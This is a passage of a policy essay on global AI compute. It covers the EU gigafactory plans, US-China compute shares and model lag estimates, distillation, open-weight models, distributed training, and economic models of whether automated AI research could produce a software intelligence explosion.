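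The funding is also less certain than the headline figure of €30 billion suggests. *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’ in a €30bn bid* (Stan, 2026) reports that €20 billion of it is supposed to come from private investors. Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026) finds that the EU has committed only €1 billion so far. Another €4 billion depends on its next long-term budget, and member states have to at least match both sums. Each gigafactory will cost at least €4 billion to €5 billion. Governments promise to spend the public money on computing time once a site is running, rather than directly on construction. That promise makes it easier for the owners to borrow.

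Some of the conditions on control are strict. An entity controlled by EU member states or their citizens must lead each project and oversee its operation. Data from the core operations must stay in the EU, out of reach of foreign courts and security agencies. These rules address two of the threats in the table, because an American cloud company could not simply shut down a gigafactory, and the host government would be friendly.

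The EU's planned AI gigafactories would still rely on American chip companies. CDE Almería's *EU launches AI Gigafactories call to boost Europe's computing capacity* reports that the European Commission signed letters of intent with AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm to secure hardware for the projects. All three companies are American, and the letters can't bind the US government.

American companies may also end up as the largest users. In March 2026, KI Bundesverband (2026), a German association of AI companies, asked the EU to exclude any consortium in which non-European hyperscalers hold a dominant position. The requirement for a European leader partly meets this request. But Open Future points out that hyperscalers can still be "anchor customers", which rent a large part of a site and may run their share outside the sovereignty conditions. The owners might need them, because nobody knows whether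 European customers will want this much compute by 2028. Europeans could then own and operate a gigafactory while an American company used much of its compute.

### What 5% of the world's compute would mean

The gigafactories are a small part of the compute that Europe is likely to host. Europe 2031 projects that the continent's compute will grow from about 2 gigawatts at the end of 2026 to 21 gigawatts in 2031, mostly in data centres that companies have already announced. At the efficiency of OpenAI's 2025 fleet, the seven gigafactories together would need less than 0.7 gigawatts.

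Europe's share ends up barely changed, however, because everyone else is building too. It rises from about 5% to 8% in 2028 and then falls back to slightly above 5% in 2031. China has 15% by then, the rest of the world 11%, and the United States a little under 70%.

These shares depend on two estimates. The first is the world total, which grows from 30 gigawatts at the start of 2026 to about 370 in 2031. Europe 2031 got this forecast by lowering an older one from the AI Futures Project, because a shortage of EUV lithography machines should slow annual growth from 2.2-fold to 1.25-fold. As a check, it calculated that about 700 EUV machines could make chips for 780 to 870 gigawatts by 2031. If half of that went to AI, the limit would be 390 to 430 gigawatts, a little above the forecast.

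The second estimate, for Europe, comes from adding up known data centres and assuming that companies will build most of what they have announced. Some of those projects will fail, which would make the forecast too high. But companies have probably not yet announced many of the data centres they will open in 2030 and 2031, so the fall after 2028 may partly reflect missing announcements rather than a real decline.

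Measuring compute in gigawatts also overstates China's share of processing power. According to the forecast, China currently has 11.5% of the world's compute in gigawatts but only about 5% in H100-equivalents. If that ratio held until 2031, China's forecast 15% share in gigawatts would amount to about 6.5% of the world's processing power, close to Europe's share.

Yet China would be much closer to being a pole, because it makes many of its own chips and its companies own most of the compute on its territory. Europe's share includes all compute located in Europe, whoever owns it. For example, one of the largest projects in France, which is expected to have 37% of Europe's compute, is a joint venture with the UAE worth more than $30 billion.

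### Three ways to get compute

Countries that want more independence could build their own compute and models, but it would be expensive. Europe 2031 describes an alternative scenario in which Europe aims for 15% of world compute in 2031, which would take about 35 gigawatts more than in the main forecast. At the gigafactories' price of roughly €40 billion to €50 billion per gigawatt, that would cost around €1.5 trillion, nearly a tenth of the market value of all Europe's listed companies. American companies might pay for some of it, but Europe would then control less of the result.

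A smaller country could try to build just one frontier developer. OpenAI spent $16 billion on cloud compute in 2025, and the cost of keeping up has risen since. The main objection to either plan is that the country would still need American permission to buy its next chips. But its existing chips would keep working if the US cut off sales, so it would have a few years to find an alternative instead of losing access overnight.

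Countries could instead pool their resources. Phillips-Robins and colleagues propose a loose coalition of democracies, led by the United States, in which Canada might contribute hydroelectric power, Norway capital and Japan chipmaking equipment. They think the coalition would need little public money because data centre companies want speed most. In their model, a one-year delay costs a 100-megawatt American data centre about $550 million, which is more than it would lose if its electricity price doubled. A typical project takes 24 months to start running in the United States and 42 in Germany. Governments could therefore attract investment by granting permits and grid connections faster, although this may be politically harder than paying subsidies.

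For a country that wants independence, the problem with this proposal is that the United States would lead the coalition. The paper calls American technology, capital and leadership indispensable. Members would have more influence in Washington and a larger share of the profits, but they would still need American permission. The coalition would strengthen the American-led pole without adding another one.

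A coalition without the United States would avoid this problem, and it might have enough compute. On Europe 2031's figures, Europe and the rest of the world would together host 16% of the total in 2031, slightly more than China. Phillips-Robins and colleagues doubt that such a group would work, because it would either be too small to compete with China or have to include governments with very different aims. The 16% includes compute in the UAE and Saudi Arabia as well as Canada, India and Brazil, and American companies would own or rent much of it. A coalition might also move slowly. The EU's members already share a budget and a court, but they have still delayed the gigafactory programme while they work out who pays.

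The third option, getting a superpower to guarantee access, is the cheapest way to start because the country pays only for what it uses. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a new 100-megawatt data centre earns nearly $200 million a month at current prices. At that rate, renting a gigawatt would cost about $24 billion a year, though most countries need much less than a gigawatt.

But the superpower can break its promise, and it is most likely to do so in a crisis, when the country needs AI most. American policy has been too unstable to make such a promise very reassuring. The AI Diffusion Rule, which would have given close allies easier access to chips, lasted four months. A country could partly protect itself by insisting on a copy of the model in a data centre on its own soil. If the superpower withdrew, the country could keep using that copy, though it would gradually fall behind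 the frontier. Guaranteed access and some national compute therefore work better together than either alone, but the combination still doesn't make the country a pole.

### Could the suppliers bargain for more?

The Netherlands, South Korea and Taiwan have bargaining power, since any one of them could stop most new compute from reaching the United States. In Europe 2031's alternative scenario, Europe uses its place in the supply chain to get more American chips, and the US share of world compute falls by about nine percentage points.

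So far, these countries have mostly used their chokepoints in cooperation with Washington, as when the Netherlands stopped ASML from selling EUV machines to China. One likely reason is that chip shortages have not held them back. South Korean companies can buy chips from Nvidia, but a large data centre there takes about 40 months to start running because the grid is slow to expand. More bargaining power over chips would not speed up grid expansion, but it would become more useful if American companies started to ration chips or reserve their best models for customers at home.

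A threat to stop supplies would also be hard to carry out. SK Hynix and TSMC earn much of their revenue from the American chip designers they would have to turn away, and Taiwan relies on the United States for weapons. If the Dutch government blocked exports of ASML's EUV machines, it would hurt Taiwan and South Korea before the United States, because ASML's most important customers for those machines are there. The ban would also take years to have its full effect, because factories could keep using the machines they already have.

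The United States could also retaliate. ASML makes the light sources for its EUV machines in San Diego, and the factories in Taiwan and South Korea use American equipment and software. Even if the Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea acted together, they could not make advanced AI chips for long without the United States.

The suppliers also have little experience of acting together on compute. The Digital Skills and Jobs Platform's *EU AI Gigafactories call open until 12 November* lists the eighteen EU members that agreed to jointly buy computing time from the gigafactories. The list does not include the Netherlands, the member with the strongest chokepoint.

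A modest bargain looks more realistic than a threat. South Korea, for example, could offer long-term memory contracts in exchange for priority deliveries of finished chips and a local copy of a frontier model. The letters of intent from AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm are a weak version of this, since the European Commission obtained them as a follow-up to a trade deal with the United States. Both sides have a strong reason to accept such a bargain, because if they withheld supplies from each other, neither would get new chips, while Huawei would keep producing them.

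## How large and lasting a lead does more compute buy?

Control over chips gives a country power over others only if AI built with less compute stays well behind. American developers have about ten times as much compute as Chinese ones, but the best Chinese models trail the best American ones by less than a year. How long the American lead could last depends on how much capability the extra compute adds and how much of that capability followers can copy.

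### From more compute to a longer lead

Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, write the standard scaling law, which links a model's error to its training compute, as:

L = A × C^(−α)

Here L is the part of the error that training can remove, C is training compute, and researchers estimate the constants A and α from experiments. Returns diminish steeply. With the constants Hoffmann and colleagues found in 2022, halving this error takes about 90 times as much compute, and a developer with ten times its rival's compute gets only about 30% less of it. That reduction can still matter a great deal, because a model that makes fewer mistakes can complete much longer tasks.

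Better algorithms and training data also let a developer reach the same performance with less compute. Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by this gain in efficiency. If a developer triples its physical compute and its methods become three times as efficient, its effective compute grows ninefold.

Suppose the leader has R times as much effective compute as the follower, and both grow by a factor of G each year. If the follower starts with 1 unit, it has G^t units after t years. It reaches the leader's present level, R, when G^t = R, so:

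t = ln R / ln G

If R is 10 and compute grows 2.5-fold a year, the follower needs 2.5 years, ignoring algorithmic progress. If shared algorithmic progress also triples efficiency each year, as *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimates, G is 7.5 and the time falls to 1.1 years.

The world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025, which would make G about 9. Sales of new computing power are growing about 2.5-fold a year, so growth in the stock should slow towards that rate and bring G back to 7.5. The table shows the catch-up time in months:

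| Leader's advantage in compute | G = 2.5 (no algorithmic progress) | G = 7.5 | G = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 times | 21 | 10 | 9 |
| 10 times | 30 | 14 | 13 |
| 17 times | 37 | 17 | 15 |

Rhodium Group projects that if Washington enforces strict controls, the ratio of American to Chinese computing power (R) in 2030 will be five if Chinese chip production grows quickly and 17 if it grows slowly. More than tripling R adds only six or seven months to the lag, because the formula uses the logarithm of R.

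"Catching up" here means reaching the level the leader has now. By then the leader will have advanced too, and it will still have R times as much effective compute. Faster progress shortens the lag in months without reducing that advantage.

The lag grows if the leader adds compute faster. Suppose algorithms improve threefold a year for both countries, but American compute triples each year while Chinese compute only doubles. China would need about 15 months to reach today's American level. A year later, the United States would have 15 times as much compute as China, and China would need 18 months to reach the American level of that date.

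The formula also assumes that both sides benefit equally from better algorithms. Fogelson and colleagues cite evidence that many advances help large training runs more than small ones, and frontier developers keep some methods secret. Both factors would make the lag longer than the table shows, but the measured lag is shorter.

### How far behind are Chinese models?

Epoch AI finds that every frontier model since 2023 has come from the United States. It also finds that Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14 months. These figures use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, and mostly reflect models from before 2026.

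CAISI (2026), a US government centre that tests AI models, put the lag at about eight months when it evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April. Its method comes from exam research. It treats models as students and tasks as questions, and assumes that the chance of solving a task depends on the model's ability θ minus the task's difficulty δ:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − δ)))

CAISI then estimates the model abilities and task difficulties that best fit the results. On its scale, every 200 points multiply the odds of solving a task by three. DeepSeek V4 scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5 had more than ten times the odds of solving a given task. An eight-month lag can therefore mean a big difference in ability.

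Other trackers compare open-weight models with closed ones, which is a reasonable proxy for China's lag because the best open-weight models are Chinese. Epoch AI measured a four-month lag this way in early 2026. *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that in hacking tests the lag was six to ten months for most of 2025 and four to seven months in July 2026, and it has roughly held since.

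Some people expect the lag to grow. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reports that it could reach nine months, partly because of export controls and a crackdown on distillation. Six to nine months seems a fair estimate of the lag in general capability in late 2026, although the best Chinese model is less far behind on some tests.

Reports that the gap between American and Chinese models has nearly vanished usually compare test scores, but a small difference in scores can represent many months of work, especially when all the leading models do well on the test. According to Business Today (2026), Stanford University's AI Index found that the best American model led by 2.7% in March, and concluded that the gap had "effectively closed". China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) gave a figure of around 3% in October.

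The catch-up formula, R = G^t, can also convert a lag into a lead. With G between 7.5 and 9, a lag of six to nine months corresponds to an effective lead of roughly three to five times. The physical lead is about ten times, so something must make up for the remaining factor of two or three.

### Why is the lag so short?

One possible explanation is that no American company has all of America's compute. The tenfold ratio already allows for this, since it compares the average top-five developer in each country, but the gap between the two countries' biggest users may be smaller. At the end of 2025, OpenAI probably had about four times as much compute as China's largest data centre tenant, a ratio that would produce a lag of eight or nine months. But this can't be the whole explanation, because much smaller companies such as Moonshot and Z.ai have built some of China's best models.

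American developers also have more customers to serve. OpenAI used about half its compute for inference in 2025, so a Chinese developer with fewer users could spend a larger share on research and training. But the gap remains when we compare individual models. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's o1, the first reasoning model, took about ten times as much training compute as DeepSeek-R1, the Chinese model that followed it, although the figure for o1 is speculative.

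Some developers use their compute badly. According to Epoch AI's data on individual models, xAI's Grok 3 used nearly 90 times as much training compute as DeepSeek's R1. The two came out within a month of each other in early 2025 and got almost the same score on the Epoch Capabilities Index. A compute lead of that size evidently doesn't guarantee a better model.

Followers also learn from the leader's discoveries. Just from seeing that something works, they know where to put their effort. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release. After OpenAI released o1, several developers built reasoning models within months, some with several times less compute.

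In *Keeping up with the GPTs*, Epoch AI doubts that such copying can make up for a tenfold gap. Even a developer that learned a new method on the day of a rival's release would need perhaps three months for a new training run, while the leader kept improving. MiniMax and Z.ai still pay for their own experiments despite copying. Ideas also flow from Chinese companies to American ones. American companies read Chinese papers, and OpenAI and Anthropic pay junior researchers about twice as much as DeepSeek does, even after adjusting for living costs.

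Public benchmarks may also make the lag look shorter than it is. DeepSeek's own results implied that V4 was about two months behind, not eight. On GPQA-Diamond, a public test of graduate-level science, V4 scored 90% and GPT-5.5 96%. On PortBench, an unpublished test in which models translate software into another programming language, V4 scored only 44% and GPT-5.5 78%. CAISI chose its tests before seeing the results, so it didn't pick them to make DeepSeek look bad.

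*How far behind are open models?* finds the same pattern across 17 benchmarks. Open-weight models were four to six months behind on public tests and eight to ten months behind on private ones. Developers can train for a public test, sometimes by accident when its questions end up in the data they collect. If the private tests are more accurate, the American lead in effective compute is around four- to sixfold, and there is less to explain.

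### What distillation can copy

Distillation is the most promising shortcut for a developer with little compute. The developer sends a stronger model many questions, collects the answers, and trains its own model to produce similar ones. The developer can throw out answers that turn out to be wrong. The stronger model's owner has already paid for the research and trial and error that made the answers good.

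Training one model to imitate another's outputs, known as distillation, takes surprisingly little data. According to Epoch AI, developers can distil the abilities of DeepSeek's R1 into another model with about 4 billion tokens, the short pieces of text that models read and write. Anthropic has accused MiniMax, Moonshot and DeepSeek of training on the outputs of its model Claude, and MiniMax may have collected about 100 billion tokens from it.

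How much a small model gains from distillation depends on the ability being copied. When DeepSeek distilled R1 into smaller models, one with 1.5 billion parameters scored 84% on MATH, a mathematics benchmark, compared with R1's 97%. But on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, it scored only 34%, compared with 62% for a version with 32 billion parameters and 72% for R1. Distillation can therefore give a small model a narrow skill, but broad knowledge still requires a large model, which takes more compute to train and run.

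Epoch AI tentatively concludes that distillation narrows a tenfold compute gap severalfold but doesn't close it. If distillation made a follower's compute three times as effective, the leader's advantage would fall from tenfold to about 3.3-fold, and the lag would fall from 13 months to less than seven. Distillation could then account for the whole shortfall. But the evidence for a threefold gain is weak, and the other explanations probably account for some of the shortfall.

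An American official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason the gap between American and Chinese AI has narrowed, but two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026) draws on more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, job advertisements and other documents, which describe increasingly sophisticated ways of using the outputs of American models. On 8 September 2026, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation, as The Next Web reported that month.

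Chinese officials had already defended distillation in talks in July, calling it a standard technique. They have a point, since American companies distil their own large models into cheaper ones, and distillation isn't illegal in itself. The dispute is about permission, because OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use their models' outputs to build competing models. Hsiao (2026), in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models*, points out that prominent American developers have built products on Chinese open-weight models, but the Chinese companies had published those models for others to use.

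A developer that relies on distillation is vulnerable to losing access to the models it distills. American companies could block suspicious accounts or reserve their best models for trusted customers. Distillation also can't show a developer how to surpass the original model. To do that, the developer needs reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks, receives a score and learns from its successes and failures. Each attempt uses compute, and difficult tasks can take many attempts.

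tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, ask what would happen to the gap if American companies slowed down. They divide China's capabilities into those it develops at home and those it gets from the United States through distillation, smuggled chips, espionage and other routes. If most come from the United States, an American slowdown would slow China too. If China could keep improving at the same rate by itself, the gap would close. The current lag is the same in both cases, but only in the second is China clearly a pole.

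### Kimi K3.1 Pro and the value of open weights

Moonshot, a Beijing company, has come close to the leading US models with limited compute. In July 2026 it announced Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters. Across 35 benchmarks that Moonshot published, K3 beat OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on 12, according to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026). Interconnects' *Kimi K3* attributes K3's performance to good execution on known methods, with far fewer resources than OpenAI or Anthropic.

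K3 was much weaker at hacking. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) tested whether models could exploit 41 real flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. The best models took full control in an average of 20 cases, and K3 in none. In a simulated attack on a company network, K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps, while the best American models completed 28.5. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain the weakness. That would make sense, because American companies block many hacking requests, which leaves little for others to copy.

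Three months later, Moonshot had fixed much of the problem. Its new model, K3.1 Pro, uses the same base as K3 but received substantially more reinforcement learning across hundreds of kinds of task (Maier 2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*). Its score on one hacking test rose from 33% to 90.5%, then fell to 81% after Moonshot removed cyberattack material from the training to limit misuse. On AISI's new simulated networks, K3.1 Pro did about as well as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic had released in June. Moonshot may well have used distillation too, but an improvement this large seems to have required a lot of its own training.

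K3.1 Pro came very close to the frontier in October. The software developer Simon Willison writes that the testing firm Artificial Analysis gave it 55 points at launch, ahead of GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon at 53 and behind only Claude Opus 5.5 at 58. Anthropic and OpenAI then released new models, and by early December K3.1 Pro trailed the top closed models by 11 to 12 points, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026). EconoTimes also reports that on another index, K3.1 Pro reached the level of a closed American model within 93 days. A follower is usually closest to the frontier just after its own release, so a lag measured then will be shorter than the average over a year.

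Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's parameters on 4 November. Anyone with enough chips can now run the model and adapt it to new tasks. At one byte per parameter, the model takes up 2.8 terabytes, so it needs the memory of at least 35 H100s. A government or large company anywhere can afford that, and it gets the result of Moonshot's training without paying for it.

Moonshot's customers can download its model, but they lack the training data, research staff and compute to build its successor, so they depend on some developer continuing to publish. Epoch AI notes that companies change their minds about whether to publish their models. Meta was the best-known American advocate of open models before it moved towards closed ones, while DeepSeek's success persuaded several Chinese companies to open theirs. Interconnects' *What comes next with open models* puts open models six to 18 months behind closed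 ones and considers the gap more likely to grow than to shrink, partly because public tests miss many of the improvements in closed models.

### Can many small sites replace a big one?

Countries and companies without a huge data centre might still train a large model by combining many smaller data centres. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, call this distributed training when one organisation coordinates distant sites, and decentralised training when volunteers or independent companies contribute chips and nobody is in charge.

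Both usually rely on data parallelism. Each site keeps a copy of the model, trains it on a different part of the data, and exchanges updates with the other sites so that all the copies match again. Sites normally do this after every training step, which requires very fast connections. Newer methods let each site take many steps between exchanges and reduce communication by as much as 500 times. When the start-up Prime Intellect trained its INTELLECT-1 model over the internet, its computers synchronised only once every 38 minutes.

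Training across distant sites could help countries with scattered compute. At their minimum sizes, the EU's seven planned gigafactories would together have about as much compute as xAI had at the end of 2025, but each site would have only a fraction of that. The UAE might also lose less by replacing its giant campus with several fortified sites. Post-training, the stage that includes reinforcement learning, suits distant sites especially well because it needs less communication between them.

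Decentralised projects are still far from the frontier. INTELLECT-1 had 10 billion parameters, 280 times fewer than Kimi K3, and did worse on benchmarks than other models of its size. Volunteers could in principle contribute a lot of hardware. Folding@home, a project that simulates proteins on donated computers, had about 280,000 graphics processors at its peak. But most home computers have much less memory and slower connections than AI servers, so the number of processors is a poor guide to what they could train.

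Spreading a training run over many sites also doesn't reduce the total computation it needs. A group with a tenth of the leader's chips still has a tenth of the leader's compute, minus whatever it loses to slower communication. The largest companies can use the same methods. OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 across several data centres, and Kryś and colleagues expect hyperscalers to train this way to get around local electricity shortages. Better methods may therefore let more actors train advanced models while also helping the leaders grow.

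They could also make the American limits on remote access harder to enforce. A company could split a training run among several cloud providers. Each would see only a small part of the work, and the link between the sites would be hard to spot if they rarely exchanged data. But a developer trying to match the frontier this way would have to rent hundreds of thousands of chips without anyone noticing the total.

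### Where followers catch up and where they don't

Whether a lag of several months matters depends on what people want AI to do. Fogelson and colleagues compare a frontier developer whose spending on compute grows exponentially with a follower whose spending stays fixed. Both benefit from cheaper chips and better algorithms, so the follower's effective compute also grows, but more slowly. If it grows by a factor of a each year and the leader's by a larger factor b, the gap in performance P after t years is:

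P(b^t × C₀) − P(a^t × C₀)

Fogelson and colleagues call a measure "meek" if this gap eventually shrinks to zero, and "mighty" if it doesn't. They prove that any measure with an upper limit is meek. A test score can't exceed 100%, for example, so once the leader gets close to that, the follower can only catch up. A measure without a limit is meek only if it grows extremely slowly, more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute.

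Chess is an example of usefulness leveling off. In 1997, IBM needed a supercomputer to beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. Any cheap smartphone can do it now. Better chess programs keep appearing, but someone who only wants to beat humans doesn't need them.

The same improvement in a model can look small on one measure and large on another. Suppose a task has many steps, and a model fails at each step with a small probability ε. The number of steps it can complete with a 50% chance of success is about 0.69/ε. If the follower fails once in 1,000 steps and the leader once in 2,000, their success rates on a ten-step task are 99.0% and 99.5%. But the follower can complete only about 690 steps with a 50% chance of success, while the leader can complete about 1,390.

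If both become ten times as reliable, the difference on the ten-step task shrinks from 0.5 percentage points to 0.05, which hardly anyone would notice. But the difference in the length of task they can complete grows from about 700 steps to about 7,000. A company that uses AI for short, routine jobs would therefore see the gap between leader and follower narrow, while one that wants AI to run a year-long research project would see it widen.

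China is better placed than the follower in this model because its compute is growing too. If American compute stays at ten times China's, the gap between them stays constant on any measure that rises by the same amount with every tenfold increase in compute. That gap would widen only if American compute grew proportionally faster than China's.

Fogelson and colleagues conclude that compute controls can preserve a lead where performance has no limit, but only delay a rival where it does. The delay can still be long, since the gap on a limited measure grows before it shrinks. Even a narrow lead can matter, because many contests reward whoever is ahead. If two militaries use AI to find and fix software flaws, a small lead could decide who breaks into whose networks, even if both systems would score above 99% on the same exam. By contrast, some abilities, such as reliably helping a novice make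 a biological weapon, are dangerous in any model that has them, even if another model is much better. Compute controls would not keep such abilities scarce forever.

### The number of AI workers

Once AI systems can do the jobs of engineers, analysts or hackers, the amount of work a country's AI can do will depend on both the quality of its best model and the number of systems it can run, which depends on inference compute. RAND made a version of this argument in 2025, when it predicted that Chinese models would soon match American ones but that the United States would keep its advantage in total compute. The first prediction was too optimistic about China, at least on Epoch AI's index, but the argument about total compute holds whether or not Chinese models catch up.

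At the end of 2025, the United States had roughly 14 million H100-equivalents and China about 2 million. Suppose both countries had the same model, used half their compute to run it, and needed one H100-equivalent for each AI worker. The United States would have about 7 million AI workers and China about 1 million. The real number of workers per chip could be very different, but the ratio would still be about seven to one. Stealing or downloading a better model wouldn't change that ratio either.

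China could make up part of the difference with more efficient models. CAISI compared the cost of DeepSeek V4 with that of GPT-5.4 mini, an American model of similar ability, on seven benchmarks. V4 was cheaper on five of them, ranging overall from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive. If costs reflect compute use, a 53% saving would let China run roughly twice as many workers. China would still have far fewer than the United States, and American developers could adopt the same methods, since DeepSeek published the model.

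Seven times as many workers wouldn't necessarily produce seven times as much. When a model makes many attempts at a single problem, the chance that at least one succeeds eventually levels off, so extra compute helps less and less. It helps more when there are many separate problems, such as millions of customers to serve or thousands of networks to defend. Fogelson and colleagues leave open how large the economic advantage would be and expect it to vary between industries.

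A country with fewer AI workers can still be a pole. China can build models close to the frontier, and a million AI workers could run a great deal of its government, industry and military. Having fewer would hurt most in contests decided by the amount of work done, such as searching for flaws in every important piece of software before the other side does. It would also hurt in AI research, if AI workers come to do most of it.

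## Could AI that does AI research turn a compute lead into lasting dominance?

If AI systems did most AI research, a country with more chips could run more AI researchers, and their discoveries would let the same chips run even more. Amodei relied on this loop when he suggested that a temporary lead in AI could become a durable one. But the loop might slow to a stop if the difficulty of making discoveries rises too quickly, or if the AI researchers spend most of their time waiting for chips to test their ideas on.

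### How the loop works

Imagine that a developer has an AI that does AI research as well as its human staff, and enough chips to run 100,000 copies. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, calculate the number of copies N as:

N = A × K / c

Here K is the compute set aside for running the copies, c is the compute one copy needs with today's software, and A is the software's efficiency, which starts at 1. If the copies find a way to do the same work with half the compute, A doubles. The developer then has 200,000 AI researchers looking for the next improvement.

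Improving AI software doesn't require building a chip factory, so this feedback loop can run as fast as the research gets done. If each round of improvement takes less time than the last, the result is a software intelligence explosion. In *Three types of intelligence explosion*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill distinguish this from loops in which AI also improves chips or makes more of them. Those loops would depend on the chip supply chain and its chokepoints.

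In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) say that software progress accelerates only if each doubling of the total research work done so far more than doubles software efficiency. To see why two is the threshold, suppose that AI researchers double the efficiency of their software in six months, which doubles their number. If the next doubling takes twice as much work, they need another six months. If it takes less than twice as much, they finish sooner, and progress speeds up.

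If each doubling of research input produces r doublings of efficiency, each new doubling of efficiency takes 2^(1/r) times as much work as the one before. The table shows how many months successive doublings would take:

| r | 1st doubling | 2nd | 3rd | 4th |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6 | 12 | 24 | 48 |
| 1 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 2 | 6 | 4.2 | 3 | 2.1 |

With r at 2, ten doublings would take about 20 months and make the software a thousand times as efficient. At the recent pace of a threefold gain each year, the same improvement would take more than six years. With r at 0.5, the loop slows down almost at once.

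Nobody knows r precisely. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, conclude from empirical evidence that the feedback could overcome diminishing returns. Whitfill and Wu are more cautious. They cite a 2024 study by Ege Erdil and colleagues, which found that r could exceed 1, but its evidence was imperfect and varied by field.

The table also assumes that twice as many researchers do twice as much useful work. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) includes a "stepping-on-toes" parameter for work that parallel teams duplicate, and it drops the assumption that AI can do everything a human researcher does. In its model, better software gets more AI research out of each chip and shrinks the share of tasks that only humans can do.

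As long as some research work still needs humans, that share limits how much AI can speed up the whole. If a tenth of a project's work needs a human and nobody can skip that part, even infinitely fast AI can make the project at most ten times as fast. A developer in that position would gain more from an AI that could take over the remaining tenth than from a million extra copies of its current AI.

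### Experiments need chips too

Even an AI that could do every part of a researcher's job would need to test its ideas. Many ideas in AI sound good but don't work, and testing one usually means training a model, which takes compute. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimates that the compute used in notable frontier training runs has grown about 4.5-fold a year since 2010, so a test at close to full scale takes more compute every year.

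The usual objection to a software intelligence explosion is that a developer with a fixed number of chips will soon have far more AI researchers than experiments for them to run. Supporters reply that more and better researchers can design better experiments, choose the most informative ones and do more of the work at small scale. In economists' terms, they disagree about whether research labour and compute are complements or substitutes.

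Whitfill and Wu turn the disagreement into a single number. They measure research effort F with a standard production function:

F = [γK^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ)L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

K is now the compute for experiments, L is total research labour, human and AI, and γ is the weight on compute. The key parameter is σ, the elasticity of substitution. If σ is above 1, plenty of labour can make up for a shortage of compute. If it is below 1, the scarcer input limits research output.

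The difference becomes enormous when labour is abundant. With γ at 0.5 and the compute for experiments held constant, adding researchers multiplies research effort by:

| Increase in researchers | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 1.8 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| 1,000 times | 2.0 | 32 | 266 |

If σ is 0.5, even an infinite number of researchers could only double the effort, while if σ is 2, a thousand times as many researchers would multiply it by 266.

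Progress then depends on effort and on how hard new ideas are to find:

dA/dt = θ × A^φ × F^λ

Here θ is a constant, λ is the penalty for duplicated work (1 means no penalty), and φ describes how the difficulty of research changes as software improves. If φ is below 1, the same research effort produces smaller and smaller percentage gains. Whitfill and Wu show that software improves explosively under these conditions:

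| Labour and compute | Condition for an explosion |
|---|---|
| Substitutes (σ > 1) | φ + λ > 1 |
| In between (σ = 1) | φ + (1 − γ)λ > 1 |
| Complements (σ < 1) | φ > 1 |

The condition for substitutes is the same as Davidson and Houlden's, since r equals λ/(1 − φ). The condition for complements is much harder to meet because it requires φ to be above 1. Ideas would then get easier to find as software improved, and a constant number of human researchers would be enough to cause an explosion. Whitfill and Wu find that fairly implausible, so they think the debate depends largely on σ.

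### Two estimates that disagree

To estimate σ, Whitfill and Wu looked at how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek responded as compute became cheaper relative to researchers' pay between 2014 and 2024. If a company buys much more compute per employee whenever the relative price of compute falls, it must find compute and researchers fairly interchangeable. They estimated σ at 2.58, meaning that when wages rose by 1% relative to the price of compute, companies used about 2.6% more compute per employee. A value that high would make an explosion possible.

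They then measured compute by the number of near-frontier experiments it could run, since each such experiment uses more compute as frontier models grow. This gave an estimate of −0.10 for σ. A negative σ is impossible in the model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

The estimates disagree because the price of compute fell while the price of a near-frontier experiment rose faster than wages. In both, companies spent a growing share of their budgets on compute. If the price that matters is that of compute, companies appear to have been replacing people with compute as it got cheaper. But if it is the price of an experiment, they were spending more on something that had become more expensive, presumably because they couldn't do without it.

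There is some reason to prefer the pessimistic version. If the size of frontier models didn't matter, including it in the calculation should have left the estimate of σ roughly unchanged, and it didn't. But the data behind that version are worse. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for most companies' research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on one report about OpenAI in 2024. This implies that the number of near-frontier experiments never changed. Denain and Wu, however, estimate that OpenAI spent about nine times as much on other research and development as on final training runs that year. A wrong ratio wouldn't bias the estimate of σ if it were off by the same factor every year, but nobody has shown that it was.

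Both estimates rest on only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. In those years, research staff were people, and their numbers changed gradually. Even a perfect estimate might not apply to a company whose research staff suddenly grew a thousandfold.

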